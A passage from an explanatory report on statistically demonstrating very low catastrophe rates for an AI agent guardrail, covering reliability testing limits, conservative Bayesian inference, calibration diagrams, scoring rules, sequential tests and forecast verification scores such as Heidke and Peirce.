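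Audits of chatbots need even more cases if the auditors might overlook a problem the first time it appears. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) assumes that an audit will reliably find a new type of misbehaviour only if the type appears at least ten times in the sample. For a 95% chance of at least ten appearances, the sample must be large enough for 15.7 to be expected, rather than 3. The study also set an upper limit beforehand on the number of new types and divided the 5% chance of error among them. With a limit of ten, the expected count for each type would have to be 20, and detecting a misbehaviour with a frequency of one in a million would take 20 million conversations.

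### Limits from aircraft software and driverless cars

Engineers faced the same statistical problem in the early 1990s, when regulators wanted critical aircraft systems to fail less than once in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

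Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long engineers would have to test software with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a 10-hour flight before they saw it fail. On average, the first failure would take 1.14 million years with one copy running, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once. Even then, one failure would give only a very rough estimate of the failure rate.

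They also considered whether engineers could repair each fault as they find it and extrapolate the improvement. In an earlier experiment on one program, the probability of failure per input fell from 98% after the first repair to less than 0.1% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the engineers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Testing reveals the common faults first, so each further improvement takes longer than the one before.

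Littlewood and Strigini approached the problem through Bayesian statistics. If an assessor starts with no opinion about the failure rate and then sees t₀ hours without a failure, the chance of another t hours without one is

t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

If an assessor starts with no opinion about a system's reliability and it then runs for some time without failure, it has an even chance of running as long again. A 50% chance of surviving a billion hours therefore requires a billion hours without failure first. Total ignorance is unrealistic, but an assessor who starts with an opinion has to justify that opinion instead. Suppose the assessor tests a system for 1,000 hours and wants to conclude that it has an even chance of running for a million. The assessor must have put that chance at 46% before the test began.

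*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applies this to driverless cars, starting from the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show at 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher. That would take 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles. If the cars were 20% safer than human drivers, the same fleet would need 11 billion miles, or about 500 years, for an 80% chance of showing that they were safer at all.

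A company can test a software agent much faster than a car, because it can run thousands of copies in simulated systems. Butler and Finelli noted this exception. If a system acts only once a day in use and each action takes a tenth of a second to test, their 1.14 million years of testing falls to 1.3 years. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, published twenty years after their first paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) agreed that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible. The main doubt is then whether the simulation and the program that judges the results can be trusted. Littlewood and Strigini also objected to being cited for a fixed limit on what anyone could demonstrate, such as a failure probability of 1 in 10,000. They had never set one, since the limit depends on the system and on the evidence people can collect about it.

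Multiplying small probabilities gets around this problem only if the predictors fail independently. If two predictors do, and each misses one dangerous action in 1,000, both should miss the same one only once in a million, and the company can check a rate of 1 in 1,000 quite quickly. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson collected 27 separately written versions of a program and ran them on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini attribute part of this to some inputs being hard for everybody. Predictors trained on much the same incident reports probably also tend to miss the same dangerous actions.

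A feasible test can't settle whether failures are independent either. In an example from Butler and Finelli, two versions each fail once in 100,000 hours, so if they were independent they would fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If they actually fail together once in 10 million hours, engineers could test for 100 years and most likely never see a joint failure.

### Using prior knowledge cautiously

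Companies usually know something about a system before they count its failures. Ordinary Bayesian inference requires them to express that knowledge as a complete prior, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) warns that with few or no failures, the conclusions depend heavily on the details of that prior, including details that nobody has grounds for. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only one or two beliefs, such as "I am 80% confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000", and then uses the prior that fits those beliefs but gives the least support to the claim.

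Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, apply this to a safety monitor in a driverless car, which either allows a planned manoeuvre or intervenes, much as a guardrail does. Suppose the assessor has confidence a that the risk meets a strict target t, and wants to claim that it is no higher than a looser limit b. If there have been no failures, the worst prior has only two points. It puts probability a exactly at t, so that a good system is no better than it has to be, and the rest just above b, so that a bad system is as hard as possible to expose. After n clean cases,

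confidence in the claim = a(1 − t)ⁿ ÷ [a(1 − t)ⁿ + (1 − a)(1 − b)ⁿ]

Applied to the running example, with a target of 1 in 10 million and a limit of 1 in a million, the formula gives:

| Prior confidence that the target is met | Clean actions needed for 95% confidence in the limit |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3.3 million |
| 80% | 1.7 million |
| 90% | 830,000 |
| 95% | None |

With 90% prior confidence, the company needs less than one clean year instead of three. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) uses a similar calculation to suggest that strong prior confidence could make testing driverless cars feasible. But 50% prior confidence saves no time compared with the rule of three, and an assessor who starts at 95% has already assumed the conclusion that the clean years were meant to support.

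The 90% therefore needs its own evidence. Salako and Muhammad suggest independent tests, the rigour of the development process and experience with comparable systems. Gaining that experience takes a lot of testing. If a development method has succeeded n times out of n, and the assessor had no opinion about it beforehand, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance of another success at (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2). A 90% chance therefore requires eight earlier successes. Showing from the record alone that each of those eight predictors had a risk below 1 in 10 million would have taken about 30 million actions without a catastrophe per predictor.

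After one loss, the worst prior is one under which a good system would almost never fail, so the loss looks like proof of a bad system. To limit this effect, the assessor has to set a floor, the lowest risk that is credible. With a floor of one in a billion and 90% prior confidence, one loss raises the requirement from 830,000 actions to about 7.7 million.

Salako and Muhammad found that an assessor's confidence after a failure can depend on how the failure was recorded. If the log shows only that the monitor failed, the assessor can regain confidence after one failure through enough clean operation. If the log also shows whether the failure was a false alarm or a miss, and the assessor has set a floor only for the two combined, confidence drops to zero and never recovers. This happens because the worst prior can assign a good system zero probability of making that type of error. The less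 detailed log allows more confidence only because it omits the type of failure. The remedy is to record the type of each failure and justify a separate floor for each type.

The worst prior also depends on the measure being estimated. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) shows that an assessor who finds the worst prior for one measure, such as the average failure rate, and reuses it for another will be too optimistic. If the company wants to know the chance that the next year will pass without failures, it needs a separate calculation. Salako (2025) works out that calculation in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*.

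### Dependent cases and changing systems

All of these methods treat each case as independent evidence. A clean year limits the rate of separate incidents to about three a year, however many actions the year contains. If each incident causes one loss, that means 3 losses per million actions. If a broken backup system turns a thousand deletions into losses, three such incidents mean 3,000 losses, or 0.3% of released actions, which is three times the guardrail's threshold. The effective sample size is the number of actions divided by the typical number of losses per incident, so here it is about 1,000 rather than a million.

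The Poisson test needs a similar correction. The company can group its actions by weekly backup test and count the weeks with at least one loss instead of the losses themselves. If the forecasts are right, the expected number of such weeks is at most the sum of the forecasts. Rejecting the predictor at four or more such weeks will therefore still wrongly reject an accurate one at most about 2% of the time, as long as the weeks are independent. But the correction makes real errors harder to detect. Suppose the forecasts are ten times too low and losses come ten at a time. Then an average of one week a year has losses, and the company's chance of catching the error falls from 99% to about 2%.

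Salako and Muhammad say independence is "only approximate, at best" for their own monitor, because one decision leads into the next. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, account for doubt about independence in conservative Bayesian inference. Their model includes the probability that one failure directly follows another, and the assessor states how confident they are that a failure makes the next more or less likely.

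Changes to the system shrink the sample further. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025) quotes a message from Lorenzo Strigini, who notes that the argument from miles driven assumes that neither the system nor its pattern of use changes. If the company updates its predictor every month, each version handles about 83,000 released actions, and a month without a catastrophe rules out only risks above 1 in 28,000 per action. The company can still add up forecasts and losses over all twelve versions, but the result describes the series as a whole and may not hold for the version now in use.

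Even a repair can make software less reliable, and Littlewood and Strigini (1993) observe that there is no limit to how much. They add that the only way to be confident in a fix seems to be to run the software for a long time afterwards. Salako and Muhammad describe more recent work that carries over evidence from before a change, but the assessor must have grounds for believing that the change was an improvement. They also describe a proposal by Peter Bishop and colleagues to start with a small fleet of driverless cars and enlarge it only as the clean record grows, so that few cars are on the road if the early confidence was misplaced.

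## Scoring and testing very small probabilities

Errors in individual forecasts can cancel out in the total, so meteorologists also compare forecasts with observed frequencies at each level of probability, usually on a reliability diagram.

### Reading a reliability diagram

The verifier draws the diagram by sorting the forecasts into groups, often 0–10%, 10–20% and so on. Each group becomes a point, with its mean forecast on the horizontal axis and the share of cases in which the event happened on the vertical axis. Calibrated forecasts give points near the diagonal. A point well above it means the group's forecasts were too low.

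For example, suppose a forecaster gives about a 30% chance of rain on each of 50 days, and it rains on 20 of them. The point lies at 30% across and 40% up. If the chance really was 30% each day, the number of wet days would fall between 9 and 21 about 95% of the time. An uncertainty bar from 18% to 42% marks this range. The point lies inside the bar, so the gap between 30% and 40% is not strong evidence of an error in the forecasts.

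A reliability diagram can change with how the forecasts are grouped. In *Stable reliability diagrams for probabilistic classifiers*, Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2021) drew diagrams for 92 daily rain forecasts at Niamey, Niger. Dividing the probability scale into 9, 10 or 11 equal parts gave drastically different curves for the same forecasts. Putting the same number of forecasts in each group doesn't solve the problem, typically because many forecasts share the value at a boundary.

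### Plotting one-in-a-million forecasts

All 998,000 released actions in the running example have forecasts below 0.1%, so a calibration diagram with ordinary axes puts them all in the lowest group. If their mean forecast is one in a million but one action in 10,000 leads to a loss, the company suffers about 100 losses a year instead of the one forecast. On a diagram 10 centimetres wide, the group's point is only a hundredth of a millimetre above the diagonal, so the forecasts look perfectly calibrated.

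On logarithmic axes, each factor of ten takes up the same distance, so a hundredfold error is equally visible at every level of probability. A group without losses can't be plotted on such an axis, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. For that group, the company can instead draw a bar running down from the rule-of-three upper bound.

The groups also need enough expected losses to be informative. One way to ensure this is to sort the forecasts from lowest to highest, add them up, and start a new group each time the sum reaches a fixed amount. Over ten years the company would expect about ten losses from released actions, which might divide like this:

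| Group | Released actions | Mean forecast | Losses expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest forecasts | 9,700,000 | 1 in 2.9 million | 3.3 |
| Middle forecasts | 247,000 | 1 in 74,000 | 3.3 |
| Highest forecasts | 33,000 | 1 in 9,900 | 3.3 |

Ten groups with equal numbers of actions would have put the middle and highest forecasts together in the top group. With equal expected numbers of losses, each group has about a 98% chance of having at most 7 losses if the forecasts are right. If the true risk in one group is ten times the forecast, that group will have about 33 losses and stand out clearly. If the true risk is three times the forecast, the group has a 78% chance of having more than 7 losses.

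With CORP, a method by Dimitriadis and colleagues, the verifier doesn't have to choose how to group the forecasts. The method assumes only that the true risk never falls as the forecast rises. It starts with a separate group for each forecast value and merges neighbouring groups whenever the event was more frequent in the group with the lower forecast. If forecasts of 10%, 20% and 30% were equally common and the event followed 5%, 25% and 15% of them respectively, CORP would merge the last two groups into one with a frequency of 20%. For one weather model's forecasts at Niamey, CORP gave every forecast between 9/52 and 20/52 the same corrected probability, 12.5%.

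CORP can't make up for a lack of events, though. If the company's only loss in a year follows an action with the median forecast, CORP assigns zero risk to the lower half of the actions and 1 in 499,000 to the upper half, including actions whose forecasts were just under 0.1%.

The curve therefore needs an uncertainty band. To see how far the curve strays by chance, the company can assume its forecasts are right, draw a random outcome for each one, rerun CORP, and repeat this many times. The software from Dimitriadis and colleagues replaces this simulation with a large-sample approximation when there are more than 5,000 forecasts. The company should keep the simulation even with a million forecasts if they imply only one expected loss, because that is a tiny sample for this purpose. The simulation treats the actions as independent, so one broken backup system that affects many actions can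 still push the curve far outside the band. A later paper, *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023), adds confidence bands that it describes as universally valid.

### The parts of the Brier score

A diagram doesn't rank predictors, so verifiers also want a number. The mean Brier score has three parts:

mean Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

If a forecaster uses the value zⱼ in a share wⱼ of cases, the event happens in a fraction oⱼ of those cases, and its overall frequency is o, then

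reliability = Σ wⱼ(zⱼ − oⱼ)²

resolution = Σ wⱼ(oⱼ − o)²

uncertainty = o(1 − o)

Reliability measures the distance from the diagonal, so lower is better. Resolution measures how well the forecasts separate risky cases from safe ones. Uncertainty is the score of a constant forecast equal to the base rate, and the forecaster cannot affect it.

Dimitriadis and colleagues use their corrected probabilities to split any proper score into similar parts. At Niamey the uncertainty was 0.244. A simple statistical method had a reliability of 0.017 and a resolution of 0.056, for a score of 0.206. The leading European weather model had a reliability of 0.066 and a resolution of 0.044, for a score of 0.266, which is worse than the constant forecast's 0.244. With only 92 days of data, chance may explain some of that. *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (2025) points out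 that chance can push even a reasonable forecaster's score above the uncertainty term.

Even when the score is split into separate terms, chance variation can hide large errors in forecasts of rare events. Ben understated the flood risk on calm days by a factor of 100, which gives him a true reliability term of about 0.000000009. Chance variation on the 1,000 stormy days, where his forecasts are right, adds about 0.000009 on average, a thousand times as much.

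### The logarithmic score

With natural logarithms, the unit of the logarithmic score (the negative logarithm of the probability given to what happened) is the nat.

If the true probability is 1 in 10,000 and the forecast is 1 in 1,000,000, the error raises the expected Brier score by

(0.0001 − 0.000001)² ≈ 0.00000001

and the expected logarithmic score by

0.0001 × ln(0.0001 ÷ 0.000001) + 0.9999 × ln(0.9999 ÷ 0.999999) ≈ 0.00036 nats

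The first term is an extra penalty of 4.6 nats in the one case in 10,000 when the event happens. The second is a small reward for greater confidence in the other 9,999 cases. The Brier and logarithmic scores have different units, so the fair comparison is between each score and that of a forecaster who states the true probability. The error makes the Brier score 0.01% worse than that forecaster's and the logarithmic score 35% worse.

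*The problem with the Brier score* (Jewson, 2004) argues for the logarithmic score with an example in which an event has a probability of 1 in 1,000, one forecaster always says zero, and another always says 1 in 400. The zero forecast gets the better expected Brier score, although a single event would refute it. Jewson would instead rank forecasters by likelihood, the probability that their forecasts gave to everything that happened, which amounts to adding up logarithmic scores. The likelihood favours the non-zero forecast only in samples that contain an event, not in every sample as Jewson writes. In a sample without events, the zero forecast wins because it gave a probability of 1 to everything that happened. In the example, 37% of samples of 1,000 cases contain no event.

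*Scoring Rules for Forecast Verification* (Benedetti, 2010) gives a more general argument. It requires that scores add up over forecasts, that each score depend only on the probability given to what was observed, and that the rule be strictly proper, meaning that only the true probability minimises the expected penalty. It shows that only the logarithmic score meets all three requirements, and that the Brier score approximates it to second order. The argument is stronger for forecasts with many possible outcomes, such as amounts of rain. For a yes-or-no event, the probability of one outcome determines the probability of the other, so the second requirement does not exclude any scoring rules.

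Roulston's *The Logarithmic Scoring Rule a.k.a. "ignorance"* also explains the score in terms of betting. A gambler divides all their money among the outcomes in proportion to their probabilities, and a casino sets fair odds from its own. Each bet multiplies the gambler's money by the gambler's probability for the actual outcome divided by the casino's. The logarithm of that factor is the difference between the gambler's score and the casino's. A gambler who gives an outcome zero probability bets nothing on it and loses everything if it happens.

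The usual objection to the logarithmic score is that a single event after a forecast of zero makes the penalty infinite. A probability of exactly zero is never justified when predicting an agent's actions, so a severe penalty is reasonable, but an infinite one makes the total score infinite regardless of the other forecasts. The company can prevent this by raising any forecast below a small floor to that floor before scoring. It should choose the floor in advance because the floor determines the penalty for an event after a zero forecast, which is 20.7 nats with a floor of one in a billion and 27.6 nats with a floor of one in a trillion.

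The other objection is that one event can decide a whole comparison. The rival predictor in the previous section, which gave every released action a risk of one in a billion instead of one in a million, gains about 1 nat in each year without a loss. One loss erases 6.9 nats, or about seven years of gains. This is the correct weight if the loss is real and independent of other losses. But the result then depends on a single decision by the judges, so the company should publish the comparison with and without any disputed loss.

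### Errors in opposite directions

Proper scores do not treat overstatement and understatement alike. For a true probability of 1 in 10,000, the expected extra penalties are:

| Score | Forecast 100 times too low | Forecast 100 times too high |
|---|---|---|
| Brier | 0.0000000098 | 0.000098 |
| Logarithmic | 0.00036 | 0.0095 |
| Itakura–Saito | 94 | 3.6 |

The Brier penalty is 10,000 times as large for the overstatement, and the logarithmic penalty is 26 times as large. An honest forecast still does best under both, but a company choosing between two imperfect predictors could choose the one that underestimates danger. CAWCR, an Australian weather and climate research centre, notes that deliberately overforecasting a rare event such as airport fog may be justified when a miss does serious harm, and that squared-error scores tend to penalize such forecasts heavily. Lowering a guardrail's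 threshold can provide the same caution without distorting the probabilities. *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2020) makes the broader point that strictly proper rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently.

The Itakura–Saito loss in the last row depends only on the ratio of truth to forecast, and researchers have used it to judge estimates of tiny probabilities. It is infinite for a forecast of zero. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, propose a family of scores that stays finite. For a true probability q and a forecast p, the penalty is

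∫ (t − q)(t + ε)^(−α) dt, from t = q to t = p

The small number ε keeps the penalty finite at zero, and α sets the balance between the penalties for understatement and overstatement. Without ε, α = 0 gives squared error and α = 2 gives the Itakura–Saito divergence. The logarithmic score behaves like α = 1 near zero. Understatement is penalized more heavily than overstatement when α exceeds 1.5.

Parulekar and Liu used these scores to compare methods of estimating how often small language models produce a particular word or word fragment, at probabilities from 1 in a billion to 1 in 100,000. With a balanced penalty, their own method beat the strongest existing one on two of three models and nearly tied on the third. With a heavy penalty for underestimates, the older method could score better because it tends to overestimate. The company must therefore choose its penalty before it sees the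 results. Parulekar and Liu calculate their scores from known true probabilities, which the company has only in an artificial test system. With real outcomes, a score that penalizes underestimates more heavily would depend even more on single events.

### Testing while results arrive

A company that finds a loss in March will not want to wait until December to test its predictor. Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel (2021), in *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration*, describe a weather forecaster in this position, who plans to test a new model after a year but notices a strong bias after six months. If she runs an ordinary test at six months, its stated error rate no longer holds, because the data determined when she tested. If she waits, an opposite bias in the second half of the year may hide the first.

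Their solution uses e-values, which are never negative and have an expected value of at most 1 if the forecasts are right. The tester calculates an e-value for each new result and multiplies them together. The product behaves like the capital of Li and colleagues' imagined gambler, except that this gambler bets against the predictor. The tester can reject the forecasts, with a 5% error rate, as soon as the product reaches 20.

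Arnold and colleagues developed their tests for forecasts of a whole distribution, such as tomorrow's temperature. For a yes-or-no event, the simplest e-value is a likelihood ratio, which is also the gambler's return in Roulston's casino. The company might bet that the true risk is ten times each forecast x. A loss multiplies the product of the e-values by 10, and an action without a loss multiplies it by (1 − 10x) ÷ (1 − x), which is slightly less than 1. Over a year without losses, the product shrinks to about 0.0001.

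Two losses within the first 65 days would be enough to reject the forecasts, as would three within 159 days. But allowing checks at any time makes the test less sensitive at year-end. Four losses lead to rejection only if the fourth comes by day 252 or the earlier ones came fast enough, whereas the year-end test in the previous section rejects after any four. A bet on a tenfold error is also poor at detecting a twofold one. The company can run several bets side by side and average their products, since an average of e-values is also an e-value. It should include bets that start at later dates, because after several quiet years the original product would be too small to reveal a new fault.

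Delayed results make the test stricter. The company's agent takes thousands of actions before the 30-day wait for restoration ends, and one hidden fault may affect many of them. *Assessing the calibration of multivariate probabilistic forecasts* (2023) gives a rule for forecasts whose outcomes arrive k steps later. To keep the error rate at 5%, the tester rejects only when the combined e-value reaches 2.718 × ln k ÷ 0.05. With daily batches and a 30-day delay, the required value rises from 20 to about 185. The company still has to count each fault only once within a batch, because otherwise a thousand losses from one broken backup system would multiply the combined e-value by 10^1000.

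### False skill from mixing unlike tasks

To say whether a score is good, verifiers compare it with the score of a simple reference forecast, usually the base rate. The skill score is

skill = 1 − (forecaster's score ÷ reference score)

A skill score gives 1 to a perfect forecaster and 0 to one who only matches the reference. Hamill and Juras (2006) show in *Measuring forecast skill* how such scores can mislead when the base rate varies from case to case.

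A hypothetical planet has two small islands where weather forecasting is impossible. Temperatures vary at random around one average on the first island and a lower average on the second. The best possible forecast is each island's usual chance of a temperature above zero. These forecasts contain no information about any particular day, so their skill should be 0. But if a verifier puts both islands in one sample and uses the combined base rate of 50% as the reference, the forecasts appear skilful. If the usual chances are 84% and 16%, the Brier skill score is about 0.46.

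The effect is large in real data too. Hamill and Juras examined 25 winters of forecasts of whether more than 5 millimetres of rain would fall in a day across the United States. The equitable threat score, which rates yes-or-no forecasts and discounts hits expected by chance, was 0.415 when they pooled the whole country. It was about 0.28 when they divided the places into six groups by base rate, scored each group separately and averaged the results.

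A predictor can score well by recognising the type of action and reporting that type's average risk. If the company's 998,000 released actions consist of 990,000 routine ones, each with a risk of 1 in 10 million, and 8,000 database changes, each with a risk of 1 in 10,000, such a predictor would have a logarithmic skill score of about 0.26 against the overall base rate. Yet it could not tell a dangerous database change from a safe one. Recognising database changes is useful, but a two-line rule could do it. To measure what the predictor adds, the company should use that rule as the reference for the skill score.

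Pooling can also let one group determine the result. In another version of the island example, the forecasts for one island had no skill and those for the other scored 0.53. The combined score was 0.50, because the second island accounted for 98% of the correct warnings. A company's overall score could similarly depend almost entirely on its predictor's performance on database changes.

Hamill and Juras recommend scoring cases with similar base rates separately and taking a weighted average if a single number is necessary. They also advise checking first that base-rate forecasts score zero. Both steps require a base rate for each group, preferably from separate data, but with catastrophes many groups will have no events. The company can then take rates from a simple rule fixed before the test, though the skill score will be less meaningful if the rule is poor.

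### A test on robots

Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin (2025), in *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?*, tested the calibration of world models that predict whether a robot will stay safe. They used a simulated racing car that should stay on its track, a simulated cart that should keep a pole nearly upright, and a small physical car that should stay in its lane. In one design, the world model compresses recent camera images, forecasts future compressed images, and passes the forecast to an evaluator that judges whether the robot will be safe.

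The racing-car data consisted of 240,000 samples for training and 60,000 each for calibrating the probabilities, setting error bounds and testing. In the calibration step, Mao and colleagues tried several ways of converting the evaluator's raw scores into probabilities. For the racing car, the most effective was isotonic regression, the procedure behind CORP. They measured calibration error as the average gap between forecast and frequency across groups, weighted by group size. For one of the world-model designs, at the longest times ahead, the results were:

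| System | Calibration error before | Calibration error after | Brier score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing car, 180 steps ahead | 0.004 | 0.001 | 0.264 |
| Cart and pole, 30 steps ahead | 0.526 | 0.012 | 0.105 |
| Physical car, 90 steps ahead | 0.243 | 0.032 | 0.138 |

The racing-car result shows the risk of relying on calibration error alone. The calibration error was only 0.001, but answering 50% every time would have given a better Brier score, 0.25.

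These failures were far more common than catastrophes. Mao and colleagues chose the systems partly because real-world records seldom contain enough safety violations, and they resampled the training data so that half of the cases were unsafe. A loss that follows one action in a million is 500,000 times rarer than the unsafe cases in that data. Training on balanced data also makes a predictor overstate the risk until it is calibrated on data with the natural proportion of unsafe cases. Calibrating it for a catastrophe would require examples that nobody has.

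Calibration error doesn't help at that scale either, because a predictor that assigns every action zero risk when the true risk is one in a million has a calibration error of only 0.000001.

Mao and colleagues also put bounds on the error within each group. For a simpler predictor without a separate forecasting stage, the bounds averaged between 4 and 9 percentage points and contained the errors on test data at least 96% of the time on average. Bounds of that size are useful for steering a robot, but 4 percentage points is 40 times the threshold of the guardrail in the running example. The bounds come from repeatedly resampling the same recorded cases, so if a group of 6,000 cases contains no catastrophe, no resample will contain one, and a forecast of one in a million will appear accurate to within one in a million. By the rule of three, the true risk in that group could still be as high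 as 1 in 2,000.

Calibrating the racing car's image evaluator on familiar cases did not ensure that it was accurate on unfamiliar ones. It misclassified 0.4% of unsafe situations as safe on normal images, and 53% on predicted images that differed strongly from its training data. Adapting the evaluator to each new image reduced the latter rate to 7%.

### Language models as forecasters

Many guardrails for computer agents get their forecasts from language models, which may be poorly calibrated even at ordinary probabilities. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) finds that the models' expressed confidence does not reliably match their accuracy. *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026) describes their stated probabilities as often overconfident.

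Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, examined how forecasts towards the tail change as models improve. They had roughly 28 models forecast quantities in a simulated strategy game, such as the size of a treasury, by giving five percentiles from the 10th to the 90th. They scored these with a rule that in effect adds up Brier scores over every threshold. More capable models did better on the shortest-range forecasts but worse on the longest-range ones, with rank correlations between capability and performance of 0.67 and −0.42. Yet on yes-or-no questions about the same games, Brier scores improved with capability.

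The trouble came from quantities whose growth accelerates and then suddenly stops. More capable models detected the growth but extended it too far, which pushed their 90th percentiles much too high. Merrill and colleagues found the same pattern in simulated epidemics and in records of COVID-19, measles, American house prices and hyperinflation, but not in simulated series with steady growth and similar crashes. One model, forecasting Brazilian prices in the 1980s, mentioned that a currency reform might end the inflation but still gave estimates about seven million times too high.

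This finding means that a company can't infer good tail forecasts from a model's general ability or from its Brier score at one convenient threshold. It is not evidence that better models underestimate catastrophes, because the models in this case overestimated the extremes. The tail in this research also begins at 10%. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), which tested models built for time series, likewise used the 10% and 90% points and left 0.1% and 99.9% to future work. The guardrail in the running example has a threshold of 0.1%, and the mean forecast for the actions it releases is a thousand times smaller.

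## Testing the alarm that blocks an action

A guardrail's threshold turns each probability into a yes-or-no alarm. Verifiers test such alarms by sorting the results into a two-by-two table. The usual scores for these tables originated in a dispute over tornado forecasts in 1884.

### Finley's tornado forecasts

From March to May of that year, Sergeant John Park Finley of the US Army Signal Corps forecast twice a day whether conditions favoured tornadoes in each of 18 districts of the central and eastern United States. Murphy (1996) tells the story in *The Finley Affair* and pools the results:

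| | Tornado | No tornado |
|---|---|---|
| Finley forecast a tornado | 28 hits | 72 false alarms |
| Finley forecast no tornado | 23 misses | 2,680 correct negatives |

Finley's tornado forecasts were right 2,708 times out of 2,803, or 96.6% of the time. Two months after he published, G. K. Gilbert pointed out that someone who never forecast a tornado would have been right 98.2% of the time. Gilbert traced the problem, now called the accuracy paradox, to the assumption that a tornado and its absence are equally hard to forecast.

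The paradox is more extreme for a guardrail. If the forecasts in the running example are right, the expected counts for a year are 20 hits (blocked actions that would have caused a loss), 1,980 false alarms, 1 miss and 997,999 correct negatives. The accuracy is 99.8%, but a guardrail that released everything would reach 99.998%. The company could not observe the hits and false alarms, but the expected counts still show how each score behaves.

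Two ratios separate the rare events from the common non-events:

hit rate H = hits ÷ (hits + misses)

false-alarm rate F = false alarms ÷ (false alarms + correct negatives)

Finley's hit rate was 28 ÷ 51, or 55%, and his false-alarm rate was 72 ÷ 2,752, or 2.6%. The false-alarm rate is easy to confuse with the false-alarm ratio, which is the share of alarms that were false and was 72% for Finley. The guardrail has a false-alarm rate of 0.2% and a false-alarm ratio of 99%, so a vendor who quoted only the rate could make it sound far less intrusive than it is.

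### Giving credit only for skill

Gilbert also calculated how many hits Finley would have had by chance. Tornadoes occurred in 51 of the 2,803 cases, so 100 alarms placed at random would have produced about 1.8 hits. Finley had 28, about 15 times as many, so he did have skill.

The Heidke skill score applies this correction to all the correct forecasts:

Heidke = (correct forecasts − correct by chance) ÷ (all forecasts − correct by chance)

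Someone who issued 100 alarms and 2,703 all-clears at random would have been right about 2,655.6 times. Finley's score is therefore (2,708 − 2,655.6) ÷ (2,803 − 2,655.6), or 0.36, where random forecasting is the reference and scores 0. The mathematician M. H. Doolittle derived this score, later named after Heidke, in 1888, but denied that it had any scientific value. He thought it was a mistake to average the successes of two different kinds of forecast, and said that removing the part due to chance only made the mistake harder to see.

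The philosopher C. S. Peirce had already published a different answer in November 1884. He imagined that an infallible forecaster made some share of the predictions and that somebody guessing at random made the rest. The share that would reproduce Finley's table is

Peirce = H − F

For Finley this is 0.549 − 0.026, or 0.52. His results were what one would expect if an infallible forecaster had made 52% of the predictions.

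### The argument for the Peirce score

Ebert and Milne compare the scores in use and argue that only Peirce's is adequate for rare and severe events. They set three requirements:

- The score must discount successes that chance would produce.
- It must judge the forecasts against the events, since a forecaster tries to match the world and cannot make the world match the forecast.
- For severe events, it must penalize a miss more than a false alarm.

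The second requirement excludes scores that measure the fraction of alarms that came true. Ebert and Milne use an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, in which a detective follows a shopper and lists what the shopper buys. If the list and the basket differ, the list is wrong. A forecaster is like the detective, so any estimate of how much better the forecasts could have been should keep the number of actual tornadoes fixed.

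For the third requirement, they compare two forecasters with the same accuracy, 98.8%. The first makes five false alarms and one miss, and the second makes one false alarm and five misses. Both have a Heidke score of 0.619, but the first has a Peirce score of 0.823 and the second 0.498. The Peirce scores differ because each miss lowers the score by 1 ÷ (number of events), while each false alarm lowers it by only 1 ÷ (number of non-events).

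The choice of score can change where forecasters set a threshold. Ebert and Milne reanalyse a method that forecasts an avalanche when at least k of the most similar past days had one. In the Swiss data, the Heidke score was highest at k = 3 and the Peirce score at k = 2. In the Scottish data, they were highest at k = 5 and k = 3 respectively. Never forecasting an avalanche would have given the highest accuracy in Switzerland, because at least 70% of the alarms there were false at every k.

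### The Peirce score on the running example

The two scores disagree far more about the guardrail than about Finley:

| | Finley | Guardrail, if its forecasts are right |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 0.55 | 0.95 |
| False-alarm rate | 0.026 | 0.002 |
| Share of alarms that are true | 28% | 1% |
| Heidke score | 0.36 | 0.02 |
| Peirce score | 0.52 | 0.95 |

Only 1 alarm in 100 is true, despite a nearly perfect Peirce score of 0.95. Doubling the guardrail's false alarms would lower the score by only 0.002, while replacing one hit with a miss would lower it by nearly 0.05.

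It may be right to accept 99 false alarms to prevent one permanent loss of customer data. But the Peirce score weights a miss relative to a false alarm by how rare losses are, regardless of what each error costs the company. With 21 harmful actions among a million, one miss counts as much as about 48,000 false alarms. If losses became ten times rarer, a miss would count as much as about 480,000 false alarms, even though a loss would be no worse than before.

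A company that wanted the highest Peirce score, which is the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate, would lower its threshold from 1 in 1,000 to the base rate, about 1 in 48,000. Blocking one more action with a probability q of harm raises the expected hit rate by q ÷ (number of harmful actions) and the expected false-alarm rate by (1 − q) ÷ (number of harmless actions). The first increase is larger whenever q exceeds the base rate, so blocking any such action raises the expected score.

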